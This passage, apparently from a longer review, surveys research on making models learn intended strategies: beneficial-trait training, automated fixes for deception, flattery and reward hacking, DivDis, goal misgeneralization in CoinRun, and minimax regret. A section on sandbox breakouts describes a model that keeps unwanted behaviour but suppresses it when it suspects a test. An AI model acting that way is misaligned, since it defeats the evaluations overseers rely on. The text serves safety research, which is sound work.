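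A stricter version used only conversations about health for the 5 percent. The model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations, including some unrelated to health. On impossible coding tasks, for example, its score for avoiding reward hacks rose from 13.6 to 40 percent. It did significantly worse on one evaluation. This resembles emergent misalignment in reverse, since a narrow set of good examples produced broad improvement.

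The conversations alone did not produce this effect. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the multi-domain conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, the model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas rewarding the beneficial traits improved it on seven. Refusals explain only part of the gains. The refusal rate rose from 13.2 to 23.9 percent on the safety evaluations and from 1.5 to 2.7 percent in everyday chat, but on questions that neither model refused, the model rewarded for beneficial traits still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

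The beneficial training also seemed to protect against later harmful training. After the researchers fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice, a general misalignment score fell by 0.08 for the model with beneficial training and by 0.36 for a model from before reinforcement learning. Both models became worse at medical advice. The comparison model had not had the usual reinforcement learning either, so the protection may come from reinforcement learning in general.

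A model might also do better on safety evaluations because it recognizes them as tests. To check this, the researchers looked at 16 evaluations that used real usage data, and the model improved on 14 of them. The average gain across the 16 was 3.6 points, which implies about 11.5 points on the other 37. The model would show this gap if it behaved better when it recognized a test, but the gap could also arise because the two groups measure different things. The gain on real usage data is harder to attribute to test recognition.

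The Anthropic report *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published in August 2026, tested narrower fixes. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop training methods for ten failures, including deception, flattery and reward hacking, one failure at a time. The best methods closed between 26 percent (flattery) and 96 percent (reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score. They also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on larger models. A method did not count if it significantly reduced general knowledge, math or instruction following.

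Each unseen benchmark tested the same failure as the training, so a gain on it can't show whether a model that flatters less has become, for example, more deceptive. An early study provides better evidence. In it, an AI agent trained a preliminary version of Claude Opus 4.8 against the ten failures with about 2,400 examples, and the model came close to the released version's scores on them. That would have been difficult if fixing one of the ten usually made another much worse. But Chen and colleagues measured only these ten, so they could have missed a shift to some other failure.

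### Fewer violations, more suspicion

Any model that can recognize a test raises the same problem of interpretation. Suppose a new model breaks out of its sandbox, an environment meant to confine it, in 2 percent of test scenarios, compared with 30 percent for its predecessor, but its outputs more often mention that it might be in a test.

The new model may have become better at staying within its limits. If so, its rate of violations should stay low in real use, and should be about equally low in test scenarios whether or not the model identifies them as likely tests. Alternatively, the change may be conditional retention, where the model keeps the unwanted behavior but suppresses it when it detects signs of a test. In that case, violations should become more common as test scenarios become harder to tell from real work.

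We can't tell from the overall rate which of these readings is right. If the new model suspected a test in 90 percent of scenarios and never broke out in those, it could break out in 20 percent of the rest and still have an overall rate of 2 percent. Comparing scenarios with and without voiced suspicion would be informative but not conclusive, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it, and the scenarios that arouse suspicion may also differ in how tempting they make a violation.

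## Ways to single out the intended strategy

The suppression methods described so far rule out one strategy, but training still determines which of the others the model learns. Developers can instead try to single out the strategy they want by training several models that disagree and choosing among them, training in situations where the intended goal conflicts with its proxies, or searching the near-optimal set for a model with some further property.

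### Training candidates that disagree

Suppose every cow in the labeled photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. An animal detector and a background detector would both fit these photographs, but one labeled picture of a cow in a desert would distinguish them. Retraining with new seeds may never produce the animal detector, so in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) trained the candidate models to differ from one another.

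Their method, DivDis, trains one network with several output layers, called heads. It needs labeled data from the original source and unlabeled data from the place where developers will use the model. The training loss is

prediction loss on labeled data + λ₁ · I + λ₂ · B.

I is the mutual information between the heads' predictions on the unlabeled data, summed over all pairs of heads. B penalizes any head whose predicted labels on this data differ from an expected mix, which stops a head from labeling every new picture a cow.

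Mutual information measures how much knowing one head's answer helps predict another's. Suppose the unlabeled pictures show a cow on grass, a cow on sand, a camel on grass and a camel on sand. The animal head answers cow, cow, camel, camel, and the background head answers cow, camel, cow, camel. Knowing one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's, so their mutual information is 0. It is 1 bit for two identical heads, and also for a head and its opposite, which disagree on every picture but use the same feature. To choose a head, developers label the pictures on which the heads disagree most and keep the head that gets the most right.

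Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on bird photographs in which every labeled waterbird had a water background and every labeled landbird had a land background. DivDis with two heads, and 16 labels for choosing between them, reached 82.4 percent accuracy on the worst group. An ordinary ensemble of two networks reached 34.8 percent, and using labels to choose the better of two such networks gave 36.0 percent. Presumably both networks had learned to rely on the background, so choosing between them made little difference.

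In another test, each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, and the photograph determined the correct label. A model trained the ordinary way did no better than guessing when the pairings changed, while DivDis exceeded 75 percent accuracy. A single label was enough to pick the better head. A heat map of the image regions each head relied on also showed which head used the photograph, so developers could choose without any new labels. Attention patterns similarly helped predict which bracket rule a model would follow.

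DivDis did not always perform best. On celebrity portraits where the shortcut was only partly reliable, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0 percent, while an older method reached 81.1 percent when developers could tune it on labeled groups.

Teney and colleagues compared models by their input gradients, which show how a model's output responds to small changes in each pixel. They trained models together and penalized pairs whose gradients pointed in similar directions. Their images had four tiles, each from a different dataset, and every tile predicted the label in training. Ordinary networks used only the simplest tile, a handwritten digit. When only one tile remained informative, their accuracy was nearly 100 percent for the digit and about 50 percent for any other tile, an average of 62.5 percent across the four tiles.

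The gradient penalty alone had little effect, because models could satisfy it by relying on different isolated pixels. Teney and colleagues therefore added a second penalty on sensitivity to changes that rarely occur in natural images. With eight models, the best one for each tile then averaged 76.2 percent. Fine-tuning the models and merging their features raised the average to 85.4 percent, just below the 85.5 percent from training directly on each kind of test image.

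These figures assume that someone always picks the best model. On tumor slides from a new hospital, the best of 12 models reached 82.5 percent accuracy, compared with 68.4 percent for ordinary training. But accuracy at other hospitals was not a reliable guide to which model was best. Labels for 1 percent of the new hospital's images, fewer than 1,000, would have been enough to rank the models almost perfectly.

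Different gradients don't guarantee that either model is the intended one. In the earlier example with two equal inputs, a model's gradient is its pair of weights. The models (1, 0) and (0, 1) have perpendicular gradients, and each returns one of the inputs. But (0.75, 0.25) and (−0.5, 1.5) are also perpendicular and fit the training data, and both combine x1 and x2 instead of returning one of them. If training produced these two, no number of labels would help a developer pick out the intended model, because neither one is it.

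### Eight rules and three labels

A developer can choose among candidate rules with very few labels. Suppose eight rules for telling cows from camels all fit the training data, and three new pictures divide the rules as follows.

| Picture | Rules that answer "cow" | Rules that answer "camel" | Correct label | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | cow | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| B | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 3, 4, 7, 8 | camel | 3, 4 |
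| C | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | cow | 3 |

If the pictures are well chosen, each label halves the list of rules, so three labels are enough for eight rules and twenty for a million. If each picture separated only one rule from the rest, the developer might need seven labels for eight rules, and a picture on which all the rules agree doesn't help.

If the intended rule is not on the list, the procedure picks a wrong rule and gives no sign of the error. The eight rules cover every possible sequence of three labels, so one of them always fits. More labels may expose the wrong rule. A rule that errs on half of all new pictures has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting ten in a row right, but for a rule that errs on one picture in 1,000, that chance is 99 percent.

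The developer also has to be able to label the deciding pictures. If nobody knows what picture C shows, rules 3 and 4 both remain, just as nobody could label the undetectable thefts in the example of the diamond and the camera. If someone mislabels picture B, the developer discards the intended rule.

Real models make scattered mistakes, so a single wrong answer is not enough to rule a model out. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that estimates how often each candidate confuses each pair of categories, then requests the label that should most reduce uncertainty about which candidate is best. On 26 tasks, the method found a model within 1 percent of the best accuracy with fewer than 25 labels more than half the time, and with fewer than 100 labels more than 80 percent of the time. It starts by assuming that the candidates' combined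 answers are roughly right. That assumption would be wrong if most candidates relied on the same shortcut, although the labels could correct it.

A developer might ask a language model to propose candidate strategies. The benchmark *HypoSpace* (2025) tests whether language models can list every rule that fits a few observations. None of the models tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, recovered any of the complex logical rules. Current models may do better.

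### When the candidates miss the intended strategy

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) examined when training models to disagree produces a useful candidate. It compared DivDis with D-BAT, which trains a second model to disagree with the first on every unlabeled input.

Each method worked best with a particular kind of unlabeled data. If animals and backgrounds are unrelated in the unlabeled pictures, an animal detector and a background detector agree on half of them. DivDis is designed for about this much agreement. If every cow is on sand and every camel on grass, the two detectors never agree, which suits D-BAT. With other mixtures, accuracy fell by as much as 30 percentage points. Neither method can work if the unlabeled cows are all on grass and the camels all on sand, because the two detectors then give the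 same answers.

Accuracy depended on the network's architecture and pretraining too. Using the second-best combination instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and no combination was best on both datasets tested. The best network also depended on the unlabeled data. In one experiment with D-BAT, a plain network reached 89.2 percent and a ResNet 56.7 percent. When only the unlabeled pictures changed, the plain network reached 55.4 percent and the ResNet 77.0 percent.

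On the bird photographs, training five candidates instead of two did not help. The best D-BAT model was 57.1 percent accurate on the worst group in both cases. Teney and colleagues did need more than two models, but their images were designed to contain four separate cues.

Benoit and colleagues also prove that a large, diverse set of models can lack a good candidate. Suppose two unlabeled pictures both show cows, and three models answer (cow, camel), (camel, cow) and (camel, camel). Any two models agree on at most one picture, so the set is diverse, but none is right on more than half the pictures. For n pictures, the proof gives a set of 2n − 1 models with the same two properties. Diversification therefore relies on an inductive bias that makes the intended strategy one of the likely candidates.

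### Training situations that separate goals

In reinforcement learning, developers can often change the situations in which the model trains. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) studies goal misgeneralization, a failure in which an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues a different goal from the one its developers intended.

Their main example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In every training level, the coin was at the right end. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided obstacles skillfully but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. The training levels had many different layouts, but in all of them, going right also led to the coin. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

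The training levels did not have to cover every coin position to single out the intended strategy. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20 percent of the level could find coins elsewhere. But some games need more variety than others. In a maze where Langosco and colleagues placed cheese near one corner, agents kept using its location as a proxy until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

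In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried the candidate approach on the same game. Their agent explored 50 levels in which the coin had been moved, without receiving any reward. A proprietary algorithm then produced two possible reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right end of the level, and a person selected the coin reward with a single choice. After training on that reward, the agent got the coin in 71.7 percent of new levels, compared with 65.4 percent for an agent trained on the average of the two candidates without the person's choice, 59.1 percent for an ordinary agent, and 55.5 percent for a policy that always moved right.

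Developers can't rely on a general rule about which feature an agent will pursue. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, and it then usually chose a yellow gem over a red line, so color mattered more than shape. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained 108 agents to reach colored shapes in mazes, most of them with one goal and then another, and tested them on 276 pairs of objects.

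The order of training also affected what the agents pursued. Agents still valued features of the first goal after training on the second, even when the second goal lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, agents valued it more and learned less about the second goal's other feature. This suggests that an earlier proxy may remain partly in place if situations that distinguish it from the intended goal are added late in training.

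### Searching for high regret

A developer who doesn't know the proxy can't choose separating levels by hand. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose finding them automatically. The regret of a policy π on a level θ is the difference between the best achievable reward and the reward the policy gets:

G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ),

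where V is average reward and the maximum is over all policies π′. Ordinary training seeks a high average reward on a fixed mix of levels. Minimax-regret training seeks a policy whose regret is low even on the levels where it is highest. An adversary, which is a second program, looks for those levels and supplies them for training.

Suppose a simulated mouse earns 1 point for reaching cheese, which is in the top left corner in 99 percent of levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages 0.99 points, so it is near-optimal with a tolerance of 0.01. Its regret is 0 when the cheese is in the corner and 1 when the cheese is elsewhere. The adversary therefore selects levels with the cheese elsewhere, and the mouse earns nothing until it learns to go to the cheese. Because the corner policy's maximum regret is 1, minimax regret excludes this proxy from the near-optimal set for any tolerance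 below 1, even though the set of possible levels is the same.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of both results. If separating levels make up no more than a share ε of training, some policy within ε of the best average reward fully pursues the proxy. But every policy within ε of the minimax-regret optimum is within ε of the best achievable reward on any mix of the possible levels. The adversary maximizes regret rather than minimizing reward because some levels are unsolvable. If it minimized reward, it could keep choosing those levels, and the agent would learn nothing from them.

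In practice, the adversary keeps a collection of levels with high estimated regret and adds new ones as it finds them. A version called ACCEL also makes small random edits to the levels in its collection. The researchers tested these methods in three mazes. Ordinary training needed separating levels to make up about 10 percent of the total in two mazes and 1 percent in the third. Regret-based methods usually needed fewer. With exact regret, ACCEL worked in all three mazes at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001 percent.

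Exact regret came from an algorithm that solves each maze, and developers of more complex systems rarely have an equivalent algorithm. The practical estimate replaces the best achievable reward with the best reward the agent has received so far on that level. If an agent opens one chest on a level where it could open three, and has never opened more than one there, its estimated regret is 0 but its true regret is 2. In a maze with keys and chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training.

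The adversary also needs a way to reach separating levels. When the training mix contained none, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them. The reward must also be correct on those levels. If the people giving rewards are mistaken there, the search will reinforce their mistakes, so the theorem about evaluation simulators still applies.

Classifiers also need data that separates the stable rule from shortcuts. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves that if a shortcut behaves the same way in all the training sources, even unlimited data may not be enough to identify the stable rule. A few sources that differ can therefore be more useful than many similar ones.

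### Choosing by a further criterion

Developers may also want a model to have properties that the training loss does not measure. Rudin and colleagues argue that such models are easier to find when the set of near-optimal models is large. Ordinarily, a user who notices a flaw in a model has to reformulate the training problem, retrain and inspect the result, perhaps many times, which Rudin and colleagues call the "interaction bottleneck". With a complete list of near-optimal models, the user can search the list for those with the desired property. For example, a bank might require that predicted risk never fall when the number of missed payments rises. Every model on the list is already accurate, so choosing one that meets this requirement sacrifices very little accuracy.

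The argument applies mainly to noisy tabular data, such as loan and arrest records, where simple models do well and programs can list them. Even there, people can apply only a limited number of preferences before the list runs out. If each preference ruled out half of the remaining models, only one or two of the 1,365 COMPAS trees would be left after ten preferences. Some preferences rule out many more, such as excluding age and sex, which leaves 33 trees and so shortens the list about as much as five halvings would.

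Most research on choosing from a set of near-optimal models concerns discrimination. Singh and Castillo note that a model drawn at random from the set may be much more discriminatory than the least discriminatory one. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Be Intentional About Fairness!* that developers should look for fair models deliberately.

United States law can hold a firm liable for not adopting a less discriminatory alternative that serves its business equally well. Retraining with new seeds may produce one, but a firm can't retrain forever. If runs are independent, the chance that the next one beats the best of n earlier runs is 1/(n + 1), or 1 percent after 99 runs. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for showing that further search is unlikely to bring a meaningful improvement.

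A low measured disparity can also be partly luck, especially if a firm has compared many models on the same small sample. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) therefore defines a less discriminatory model by its expected performance on new people. The paper proves that finding a less discriminatory model at a given level of usefulness is computationally intractable in general. Practical methods still reduced disparity on new data in some cases, sometimes with no loss of usefulness.

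A more basic objection is that developers can select only for properties they can measure. The bank can read a small decision tree to see how it handles missed payments. To check whether a large network detects cows rather than grass, developers would need pictures of cows without grass or grass without cows, or a reliable way to read the network's internals. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, recommends more precise requirements, tests designed around them, knowledge of the subject and better data collection.

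Averaging the models does not replace this work. D'Amour notes that when models vary widely on such a test, their average can do worse than the best one, as it did in the example with two equal inputs.

### What each method requires

| Method | What developers must supply | Main ways it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Train disagreeing candidates | Unlabeled data in which the cues conflict, and a few correct labels | No candidate uses the intended strategy, or nobody can label the deciding inputs |
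| Train in separating situations | A way to generate such situations, and a correct reward in them | The situations never arise, or the regret estimates are wrong |
| Select by a further criterion | Many accurate models, and a measure of the desired property | No model on the list has the property, or the measure is itself a proxy |

Edits that remove shortcuts, and the certificate that comes with them, require a list of the shortcuts instead.

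For CoinRun, developers could meet any of the requirements in the table by moving the coin. They could then show a person two candidate goals, give the usual reward in the new levels, or count how often each of many trained agents gets the coin. Someone training a language model to answer honestly would find this harder. Candidate models might disagree about a question that no person can answer, training on that question would have no reliable reward, and a measure of honesty based on human judgments would favor a model that predicts those judgments.
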